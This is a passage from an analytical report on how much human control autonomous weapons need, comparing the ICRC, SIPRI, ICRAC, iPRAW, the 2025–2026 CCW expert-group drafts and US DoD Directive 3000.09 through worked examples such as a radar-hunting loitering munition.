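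Fixed limits make some assessments easier, because checking whether a target profile is designed to detect people is simpler than judging whether supervision makes an anti-personnel weapon acceptable. The limits also exclude some uses that the 2020 scheme might have allowed, such as the troop-carrier munition on a nearly empty road. But duration, area and supervision remain adjustable, and the 2025 paper gives no maximum in minutes or square kilometres. The ICRC was still commenting on the UN draft in August 2026.

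### How far to adjust each control

An assessor can use the 2020 scheme to identify which controls exist, but not to determine how strict each one must be. Boulanin and colleagues largely accept this limitation. They want users to decide case by case and warn that writing the criteria in technical detail could be counterproductive.

SIPRI's report the following year, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), concludes that lawful use requires people to be able to foresee a weapon's effects, manage its operation within the rules, and trace what it does back to those responsible. But it finds no general answer in the law on how people and machines should share the work.

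This is difficult partly because states read the law differently. Some may think it regulates only the effects of an attack, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the effects are lawful. On that reading, an assessor might accept the munition without an operator if the road were quiet enough. Others may think the law also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. They would want to know who made those judgements, however low the risk of a mistake.

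The scheme can still help an assessor compare arrangements. Closing the road and keeping the operator gives more control than only keeping the operator. It is harder to say whether a four-minute search without an operator gives more control than a 40-minute search with one, because that depends on how likely the enemy is to jam the link.

A government could go further by setting a maximum risk. If it accepted a 1% chance of a wrong strike, the munition could search without an operator only until it had encountered two civilian vehicles, which would take about two minutes at normal traffic levels. The scheme does not include a recommended maximum. Even if the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle were low, a strike on the right one could do excessive harm to civilians nearby. Boulanin and colleagues regard what counts as excessive as a value judgement that a person has to make in context, and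 they do not think a number can replace it.

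## Requirements that change with target, place and mission

An operator in a town may need minutes to decide whether a vehicle is a lawful target, while a warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) argues that no single standard of human control fits both. Sauer accepts that a frigate's combat system is under human control even when it selects and fires at targets by itself, as long as it attacks only anti-ship missiles and the crew use this mode briefly, on uncluttered sea. For a tank gun that uses AI to speed up targeting in a town, he would require a person who understands the situation to trigger every shell.

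A minimum for all weapons has to be low enough to allow the least worrying weapon that states want to keep. If a treaty applied the tank standard everywhere, navies would have to give up missile defences that few people object to. But under the frigate standard, a weapon in a town could fire on its own as long as someone had switched it on for a short time.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 paper for the expert group ICRAC, that some earlier proposals were too permissive and others too restrictive. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. That may be enough for a military site whose position they know, but a loitering weapon over a populated area may attack whatever appears after planning ends. Other proposals prescribed one strict form of control for every weapon,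 which risked banning defences against rockets and shells.

### Sharkey's five levels of supervision

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, then chair of ICRAC, took a strict position. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapted a five-level scale from research on how people supervise machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini later used the scale with small changes.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
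|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable | Possible exception |
| 4 | A program attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for defence |
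| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involved | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's verdicts rest on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Automatic thinking is good enough for tennis, but it leads people to jump to conclusions, favour a computer's suggestions and ignore missing evidence. They may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy because they haven't noticed the wolf that is after his goats. Deliberation could correct the mistake, but stress and time pressure easily disrupt deliberation.

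This is why Sharkey rejects level 3, even though a person approves every strike. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. He considers level 4 worse, because the attack goes ahead if the operator hesitates, whereas the law favours protecting civilians when there is doubt. His example is the Patriot system's friendly-fire incidents.

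Sharkey keeps ICRAC's 2014 demands for full awareness and a way to abort an attack quickly, and also asks for active mental involvement and time to deliberate. A crew defending a ship against several missiles could not meet those conditions, and Sharkey makes no exception for such crews.

### Three roles for the human

Amoroso and Tamburrini let the required level of human control vary, as long as a person can still perform three roles. The first is to act as a fail-safe. Machine-learning systems sometimes make strange mistakes that a person would easily notice, so someone must be able to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians.

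Human control must also be close enough to the attack for the person to be answerable for it. International criminal law generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a court might convict nobody for an unlawful strike that no one foresaw.

The third role is moral agent. Amoroso and Tamburrini think a human should make any decision affecting people's lives, bodies or property, including those of enemy soldiers, because otherwise the victims cannot appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side.

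An assessor can use the roles to judge whether a lower level of human control is acceptable. Shooting down an incoming missile raises much less concern about dignity than attacking a crewed tank, because nobody is inside the missile. But an assessor cannot calculate the required level from the roles. Someone who gave more weight to the fail-safe role than to dignity could accept a very accurate weapon that someone else would reject.

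### The rules as a decision table

The proposal consists of a default and a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part of each rule describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of supervision. The default is levels 1 and 2, which apply unless states have agreed on an exception for a specific type of weapon and use. The table lists the default and the exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest states consider.

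| Situation | Mission and target | Place | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything without an agreed exception | Any | 1 or 2 |
| Planned strike | A military target that people have already identified and located | Any, if a person confirms that nothing relevant has changed | 3 |
| Empty surroundings | Targets found during the mission, including people and crewed vehicles | High seas or desert, if a person confirms that no civilians are there | 3 |
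| Defence | Exclusively defensive tasks, such as stopping shells and rockets | Not specified | 4 |
| Less predictable weapon | Any target, if the weapon loiters, learns or works in a swarm | Any | Strong reason for 1 or 2 |

Level 5 is not allowed even as an exception. The closest case is an attack so limited in space and time that a person still clearly chooses the targets. For example, an operator may fire several missiles at a particular line of tanks and have the tanks divided among them automatically. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, because the operator has already chosen all the targets.

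### Running three cases through the table

A ship's missile defence falls under the defence exception, so the crew may let it fire as long as someone supervises and can stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that a sudden mass attack may require a response too fast for people to follow. They suggest compensating through the display, for instance by using colours to show how closely each object resembles a known projectile. The crew would then have real control over whether the system was switched on but perhaps very little over individual shots.

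The wording "exclusively defensive" could also be abused, since a government could apply it to a gun that destroys incoming rockets and then fires back at the launcher. Amoroso and Tamburrini later narrowed the exception to defence against objects. They also gave an example of a rule that applied only in sufficiently orderly surroundings.

For a strike on a radar in open desert, the required level of control depends on what the attacker knows. If planners have already located a fixed radar, the operator only has to confirm at the end that nothing has changed, which is level 3. A loitering munition that searches for any radar of a certain type might also qualify for level 3 because the surroundings are empty. But loitering is a strong reason to require level 1 or 2, and Amoroso and Tamburrini do not say which consideration takes priority, so two assessors who agree that the desert is empty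 could still require different levels.

A munition that dives at a matching signal without human approval is at level 5 and fails on either reading. The table is stricter than the ICRC's 2025 proposals, which might permit such a munition against a military radar where no civilians are present and supervision is infeasible.

No exception applies to vehicles moving through a city. A program may list possible targets, but the operator must choose the target and have enough time to think. If the same vehicles are parked in a depot that planners have already identified, the planned-strike exception applies and approval is enough. That seems too permissive in a city, where a school bus may pull up outside the depot a minute before impact. Limiting where the exception applies would make it safer.

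### iPRAW and a catalogue of scenarios

iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, made the point about returning fire in a statement to the UN expert group in 2019. It compared a system that intercepts incoming munitions with one that also attacks their source. Both select and attack targets without human intervention. In the first case, iPRAW thought that good design and continued supervision could provide meaningful control. In the second, a person would have to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement before using force there.

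iPRAW does not assign a level to each context. It asks whether the operator understands the situation and can intervene, and applies both requirements to the design of the weapon and to its use. The terms "control by design" and "control in use" go back to iPRAW's *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS*, from 2018. Sauer explains the difference as one between a minimum standard that designers must build in and control that people exercise case by case.

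The operator doesn't have to understand the software, but the interface has to show why the system produced a result. If something fails, the design should stop the use of force immediately, give the operator time and information, and make clear what the operator has to do. These requirements can be the same for every weapon of a given type, but what the operator needs to know about the surroundings depends on the attack.

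An assessor could use the decision table to establish that a desert strike needs a person's approval, and iPRAW's requirements to help establish whether that approval was meaningful. An operator who saw only a symbol labelled "radar" would satisfy the wording of level 3 without understanding the situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise this danger and want weapons to give their users understandable information and explanations. They consider weapons that cannot do so incompatible with meaningful control, and concede that this currently excludes most systems based on deep neural networks.

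The more recent UNIDIR *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) gives assessors a shared set of possible uses on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. It does not prescribe answers. Officials can vary the circumstances, apply their own country's doctrine and law, and use the scenarios in weapons reviews or to test rules on human control.

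Persi Paoli and colleagues deliberately draw no legal conclusions. Earlier UNIDIR research found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from older disagreements about the laws of war. Two governments could therefore run the same city scenario and require different levels of supervision. If they published their answers, outsiders could at least see where they differed.

### Does "context" let each state set its own standard?

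The legal case for varying the requirements is strong. The ICRC (2026) says that the rules on distinguishing civilians, avoiding excessive harm and taking precautions all presuppose human judgement about the specific context. Participants at a workshop reported by SIPRI (2023) also argued for keeping people involved because some of these judgements cannot be translated into technical indicators. A rule that ignored the difference between open sea and a market square would therefore omit much of what the law requires commanders to consider.

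But a government can use the same premise to justify almost anything. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) also rejects a "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". It describes American policy as a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the American objection to a single level with approval, although they want much stricter rules. If every state may decide what its circumstances require, an assessor can only check whether each state followed its own policy. States are still arguing over the term "context-appropriate" in the UN drafts for much the same reason.

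Amoroso and Tamburrini's best answer is the strict default, under which level 1 or 2 continues to apply if states cannot agree on whether a weapon deserves an exception. This gives a government that wants less supervision a reason to make its case to others, whereas under a vague standard it can go ahead without their agreement.

The exceptions would also have to be a closed list, agreed internationally and written for particular weapons and uses. A navy could not extend an exception for missile defence to attacks on patrol boats by calling the boats a threat. iPRAW likewise thinks national weapons reviews are not enough on their own.

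A state that wanted to use an exception would carry the burden of proof. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that it might have to tell the other parties which weapons it wanted to treat differently and why the exception covered them. They also cite a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep records of each engagement. A treaty organisation could ask to see these records if there were enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation.

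These replies would considerably reduce the room for self-serving judgements, but they depend on a treaty that does not exist. Somebody would also still have to decide whether a desert is empty enough or a task is exclusively defensive. Those questions are narrower than whether control was "appropriate", and investigators could check some of the answers afterwards against satellite images or engagement records. States that rely on missile defence would probably insist on agreeing an exception for it before accepting the default, so the list of exceptions could become the hardest part of the negotiation.

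CNA (2018), an American research organisation, objects to the default itself. It would rather focus on preventing civilian casualties than on requiring a particular form of human control. It attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to people misidentifying targets. In one case, they mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons.

The figure shows that a person pulling the trigger can still make a bad decision, but it doesn't show that a machine would have identified the girls correctly. It also fits Sharkey's account of what happens when people judge ambiguous scenes too quickly. Level 2 at least lets a machine help identify targets while leaving the choice to a person who has time to question the machine's identification. If tests showed that a machine made far fewer mistakes in a particular setting, its users would have a serious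 argument for an exception, but its accuracy would not resolve concerns about dignity or responsibility.

### When the context changes after launch

An exception granted because a place is empty makes sense only while the place stays empty. According to iPRAW, the operator has to maintain an understanding of the situation throughout the operation, because civilians may arrive and soldiers may surrender or be wounded. Limiting where and when a weapon operates can reduce the harm if something goes wrong, but iPRAW points out that these limits do not make the weapon itself more predictable.

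The level of control determines whether and how a person can respond to a change. At level 3, the operator checks the target before approving the strike and can refuse if the radar is now beside a family's tent, provided his image is wide enough to show it. At level 4, he must notice the tent and intervene before the weapon fires. At level 5, whether the strike avoids the family depends entirely on what the commander predicted at launch.

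Even in a desert, the longer a munition flies, the harder it is to predict whether civilians will enter its search area. Suppose it flies for 20 minutes and civilian trucks can travel at 60 kilometres an hour. A truck could cover 20 kilometres in that time, so to be sure before launch that none would enter the search area, the unit would have to know that there were none inside it or within 20 kilometres of its edge. For a two-hour flight, the distance would be 120 kilometres. Few units could watch that much ground, which is a practical reason to require a person's approval just before the strike.

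If civilians arrive, the exception no longer applies and supervision should return to level 1 or 2. That is possible only if the weapon gives the operator the images and controls to choose targets himself. A weapon built only for level 3 would have to break off the attack. It should also break off if it loses its radio link while waiting for approval, because continuing would drop it to level 5.

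A ship can have the same problem without launching anything new, if its crew switches on automatic missile defence in open water and then sails into a busy ferry route. An assessor should find out who decides that the original conditions have ended, how quickly that person would know, and whether the system can fire in the meantime. Planners and designers have finished their work by the time the ferry appears. For a similar reason, Emily Defina, writing in Grounded Curiosity, puts the main emphasis on the user's control at the point of use, including during a specific attack.

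## The control measures in the UN expert group's text

Governments have negotiated a list of control measures under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they have not agreed on a stricter, closed list of exceptions like the one Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted. The convention has 128 parties and prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its expert group on autonomous weapons decides by consensus, so any party can block a text.

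Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented. The version of 18 December 2025 requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but does not define the phrase, so most of its practical meaning comes from the measures listed beneath it. In den Bosch had submitted a background paper on the phrase in 2025, which is included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Delegations were debating its meaning that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

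### The December 2025 draft as a checklist

The table lists the measures from the GGE on LAWS draft and sorts the evidence for each into three kinds. The draft contains only the measures.

| Measure | Evidence from the design | Evidence from actual use | Legal judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | Whether the system records who gave each order | Who authorised and supervised the attack | Did a person assess the legal duties properly? |
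| Effects that users can anticipate and control | Test results from varied conditions | What the users knew about the area | Could they anticipate the effects well enough? |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Whether users can set each limit and the weapon obeys it | The values they chose | Were the limits tight enough? |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Whether the software can change them by itself | Whether anything changed during the mission | Was a change significant? |
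| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction | How quickly and reliably it works | Whether jamming or inattention got in the way | Could the attackers still call off an unlawful strike? |
| Defined perimeter, and military objects only | Whether the weapon stays inside a boundary, and what matches its target profile | Where users drew the boundary | Were the objects inside it military? |

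The measure on mission parameters is probably the easiest to check on a design. For example, when a loitering munition finds no radar in its search area, the design passes if the munition can only fly home or destroy itself, and fails if its software can enlarge the area without human approval.

The draft also covers changes through "real-time machine learning", which are harder to detect. A system that keeps learning in flight could start classifying different signals as radars without altering any setting the operator can see. To detect this, a tester would have to give it the same signals before and after a flight and compare its responses.

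The draft joins the options for deactivation with "and/or", so a weapon that no one can call off after launch would still satisfy this measure if it destroyed itself when it found no target. The sensor-fuzed submunitions that Musco Eklund examined work this way.

The measure on effects depends much more on the people involved. The draft requires that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects, so an engineer's knowledge counts only if it is passed on to the user. The limits on scale also need evidence from both design and use. A munition that destroys itself in its first strike can't exceed one engagement, whereas an aircraft with eight missiles needs a setting that stops it after the number of engagements its commander approved. A design review can confirm that the setting works, but only the mission plan shows how many engagements the commander approved.

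A person must also assess the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. An assessor can check that an officer signed an order, but deciding whether she properly considered the clinic beside the radar requires knowing the law and what she knew at the time.

None of the measures has a numerical threshold. Like Article 36's "sufficient", the words "adequately", "significantly" and "timely" leave the required level undefined. The list is also open-ended and uses only "should" for what states are to do, so a government that skipped one measure could argue that the others made up for it.

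The draft's prohibitions are firmer. For example, states may not use an autonomous weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require in the circumstances. A reviewer could treat this requirement as a minimum and use the control measures as evidence of whether a weapon meets it.

Separate sections cover testing in realistic simulations, training, bias in data, people's tendency to trust machines too much, and understandable screens and controls. These measures are easier to document than the quality of a commander's judgement because much of the evidence for them would be in test reports and training records.

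### From the draft to the final report

The group revised the text several times in 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a rolling text of 5 June, a draft final report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegates reached agreement early on 5 September, after closed talks that ran until three in the morning.

The December draft did not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft included all four terms, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed them. States therefore added the terms during 2026 and took them out in the last days of the talks.

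The table sets out the main changes and what they mean for an assessor.

| December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Control needed for compliance with international law, in particular humanitarian law | Narrowed to humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch | Little basis for judging a weapon by human rights law, for instance in policing |
| Chain of command, with due regard for ethical considerations | Ethical reference cut, according to Human Rights Watch | No basis for objecting to a lawful weapon on ethical grounds |
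| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Mission parameters still covered, in paragraph 36(d), on the last evening | Testers can still compare settings before and after a mission |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon still in the draft on 1 September | Testers could measure the delay |
| Military objects only | Gone by July | A much wider choice of targets can pass |
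| States to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | Removed on 3 September | A failed weapon raises questions about its use but not, under this text, about its sale |
| Measures to be taken into account in design and development | References to design and development cut, according to Human Rights Watch | Less reason to ask for a control before the weapon exists |

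In den Bosch describes the scope slightly differently from Human Rights Watch. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, he speaks of control to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". He also says the final report specifies how people exercise control and lists measures for doing so. The final report therefore kept the principle and some form of checklist.

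Dropping design and development from the control measures matters because users can't add some controls later, such as a timer that ends the search. Reviewers could still ask about the timer in a weapons review, which the final report covers separately. But they would have to rely on their own country's legal duties or procurement rules, because the control measures would no longer call for designers to prepare for such controls.

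The group also changed the central phrase from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean campaigner who attended. The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported the new order. Egypt objected that a state might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to the machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also wanted human judgment to come first.

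Ireland and Norway had pushed for a sentence that partly addresses this objection. Under it, people must decide which measures the laws of war require and put them into practice, however a state exercises control. An assessor could therefore ask who decided that a 20-minute search was short enough, which an automatic cut-off would not show, and whether anyone set the timer.

### Which weapons the checklist covers

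An assessor first has to know whether the text covers a weapon. Shortly before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch stated for the record that this depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. The text would therefore cover a gun with a fully automatic mode even if its designers expected crews to fire it manually most of the time.

The group disagreed about an exclusion for weapons used against a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. If people have chosen a tank formation, for example, a weapon that divides those tanks among its missiles may fall outside the text. The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted the words "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan feared that a state might describe a target profile, such as everyone in uniform or carrying a weapon, as a group. The rules would then not cover a weapon that selected its own victims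 from that group.

The final report kept the phrase "specific group of targets", which OhmyNews regards as a dangerous loophole. In den Bosch's explanation closes much of it. According to a UN transcript, he said the planners or operators must have determined the group themselves, and that a class from which the system picks its own targets does not count. On that reading, a munition that searches for any radar of a certain type is covered, because the operator has chosen the type but not the radars. However, his explanation is in the meeting record, and a government reading only the report could miss it or disagree with it.

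### Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable

The four terms would have helped assessors, who could have requested fairly specific evidence for each. Testers could check predictability by running the same scenario many times and seeing how much the weapon's behaviour varies, and reliability by counting failures.

The terms also raised the question of how predictable and reliable a weapon must be. As the ICRC describes it, the July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. A later version dropped the qualifier, and in the transcripts published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Australia and Singapore asked for such a qualifier to be restored. Their request was reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but "adequately" would again have let each state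 set its own threshold.

Britain argued that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning. It wanted the text to refer only to explainability, meaning that people who develop or use a system can understand why it behaves as it does. In Britain's view, "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing a system's history, data and decision logic. Tracing an outcome to a responsible person is a different task, though records of these could help investigators do it.

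Ukraine thought the requirement for predictability and reliability was common sense, because any responsible user would want both. Mexico said the terms provided a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability.

On 3 September In den Bosch tried to save the paragraph by explaining what the terms meant in this context. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in the laws of war, according to a UN transcript. Another UN transcript shows that Chile was already complaining that explainability no longer had the same status as the other three. Human Rights Watch's account implies that all four terms were gone within the next day and a half. It attributes the weakening of the report to several states, including Russia and the United States. Austria also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

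The loss to an assessor varies by term. The rule that users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects partly implies predictability, since nobody can anticipate the effects of a machine that behaves erratically. According to In den Bosch's summary, the final report also requires that people can understand how weapons are used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A reviewer could use that requirement to ask for test results, including failure rates.

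Explainability and traceability are harder to establish. A munition might hit the right radar in 99 out of 100 trials without anyone knowing which features of the signal it relied on. Its users might reasonably expect it to work under similar conditions but not know when a civilian transmitter would fool it. If it then hit a clinic and kept no record of its sensor data, investigators could find out who launched it but perhaps not what triggered the strike.

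Under the July paragraph, reviewers would have had a reason to reject such a design or demand better records. They can still do so under national rules, but a manufacturer could reply that the international text requires neither.

### Disagreement over common criteria

Support for binding rules grew while the text became weaker. Thirty-nine parties to the convention and three observer states backed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the convention. Those 70 are about 55% of the 128 parties, enough to win a majority vote but not to reach consensus.

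Austria wants common rules because it fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which it thinks could undermine international law.

Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient.

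Russia's argument that states need different methods has some merit, but it does not justify letting each state decide whether its own methods are good enough. States could choose different methods and still have to produce comparable evidence that their operators understood the weapon and limited its effects.

Türkiye joined the consensus with several reservations, some of which would matter to an assessor. It denied that references to control set a new legal standard, and it said the paragraph on mission parameters still lets a weapon navigate and protect itself within limits that a person has authorised. A munition could therefore change course to avoid gunfire. That seems reasonable as long as the detour does not take it into an area that nobody has assessed.

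Türkiye also said that the report does not require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. An outside assessor might need all three to find out why a target-recognition system made a particular mistake. Türkiye does not belong to Additional Protocol I either, and it said that each state would conduct weapons reviews according to its own obligations. The paragraph on reviews could therefore mean different things for two states that both accepted the report.

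The ICRC, by contrast, wanted to add its two fixed limits to the July draft, which it called a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations in its August paper. The limits would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ICRC said the second limit had appeared in earlier drafts, including the December one, although the wording there was only "military objects".

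The ICRC also insisted on keeping the four terms and the detailed control measures. Going by Human Rights Watch's account, the final report therefore lacks some of what the ICRC considered essential. Human Rights Watch still thought the report was good enough to start negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the text and decide by consensus how work should continue. Austria had warned that another mandate limited to discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements.

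Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference did not adopt their proposal. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block a decision.

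The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

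The deleted provisions could return during these two years. When In den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons, he explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He suggested that states could reconsider the paragraph if they negotiated an instrument.

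## National approval rules that work as control checklists

While the UN talks continue, some governments already have their own checklists. The US Department of Defense has one of the most detailed, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets out what senior officials must verify before the armed forces develop an autonomous weapon and again before troops use it. Britain, Australia and China have published looser rules or criteria.

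The campaign group Article 36 wanted weapons reviews to assess human control, and the American directive requires this for some weapons. A weapon that fails the review is not supposed to go ahead. But the department applies the rules to itself, and it seems never to have published a result.

### Which version applies

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 list of three components, were both involved with it. Scharre led the group that drafted the original, according to the introduction to *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), his commentary on the revision. Horowitz, who was running the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office by 2023, called the new version "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported.

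The directive may soon change again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public, so outsiders still have to work from the 2023 text. Congress may hear of a change first, because the defence secretary has 30 days to notify its defence committees and explain the reasons.

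### What a weapon has to show

The table summarises the two sets of checks.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Trials have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon stays within what its users intend, or else stops or asks the operator | Not listed again, but general policy still requires it |
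| Risk to others | The design and planned use take account of it | Not listed again |
| Failure and tampering | The design addresses both | Safeguards work, and someone monitors for new risks |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correcting faults | Not listed | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
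| Interface | Not listed separately | Trained operators can understand it, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| Training | Not listed separately | Operators and commanders learn the weapon's limits |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Officials also check that systems with AI are consistent with the department's ethical principles, which include being able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

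Most of the early checks concern designs and plans, while the later ones require evidence. Suppose the army wants a loitering munition that searches for a certain type of radar. Before development, the designers could present plans for a timer and a boundary. Before fielding, testers would have to show that ordinary trained operators can set both and understand what the munition will do when the time runs out.

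Formal development begins after the early work on maturing the technology, so engineers can do a good deal of research before the first review. But because "fielding" includes sending a prototype into operational use, a unit can't avoid the second review by calling its new munition an experiment and using it in combat.

The condition on time and area requires only that the weapon finish within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If a commander wants a two-hour search of a whole valley, a munition meets the condition if it searches for two hours and stays in the valley, but not if it keeps flying for a third hour. Article 36 and the ICRC also ask whether two hours is too long. The directive leaves most of that question to lawyers, the commander on the day and the separate check on risks to others.

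If the munition can't keep to its limits, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. If its radio link is jammed, it can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement. Testers could check this by jamming the link and seeing whether it does.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate for weapons. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean removing all risk by never attacking. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive does not say what those thresholds are.

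### Who signs and which weapons are exempt

Three officials must approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises them.

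Four groups of weapons do not need these signatures:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against fast or massed attacks by firing at equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment

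The exemption covers only the senior review. These weapons still need testing, a usable interface, trained operators and a legal review, and someone must document why the exemption applies. The two groups of defensive weapons need an operator who can stop them before they do unacceptable damage.

The exemption for defence resembles the one Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed, but it has no condition about whether the target is crewed, so it could presumably cover a gun that fires at a crewed aircraft attacking a ship.

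Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends largely on whether it is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous. The directive states that a type of target, such as a model of tank, is not a "specific target group", so the radar-hunting munition is autonomous and needs the review. In den Bosch interpreted the UN text in much the same way, but that interpretation appears only in the meeting record, while the American definition is in the directive itself.

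Some missiles are hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. A "lock-on-after-launch" missile flies towards a target that the operator has chosen and finds it with its own sensor near the end of its flight. The directive treats it as semi-autonomous if the user's tactics maximize the chance that only that target is in view when the sensor switches on. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a lone ship but effectively autonomous when a crew fires it into a busy strait. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, but they would usually be the ones to notice a breach.

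The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or software that is not itself a weapon. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them. *Defining Autonomy* argues that excluding such software no longer makes sense, because software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike may do more to determine an attack than the munition does. If that software only recommends targets, an officer may approve hundreds of them without much thought, and the directive would never require senior review.

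An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to take it outside the original approval. For a munition approved to attack radars, adding trucks to the target profile would probably require a new review. A software update that improved its recognition of the same radars might not, and someone in the department has to decide.

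The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The weapon must still undergo testing and a legal review, but three senior officials no longer have to sign off on it. The directive does not define urgency, and commanders are most likely to claim it during a war.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

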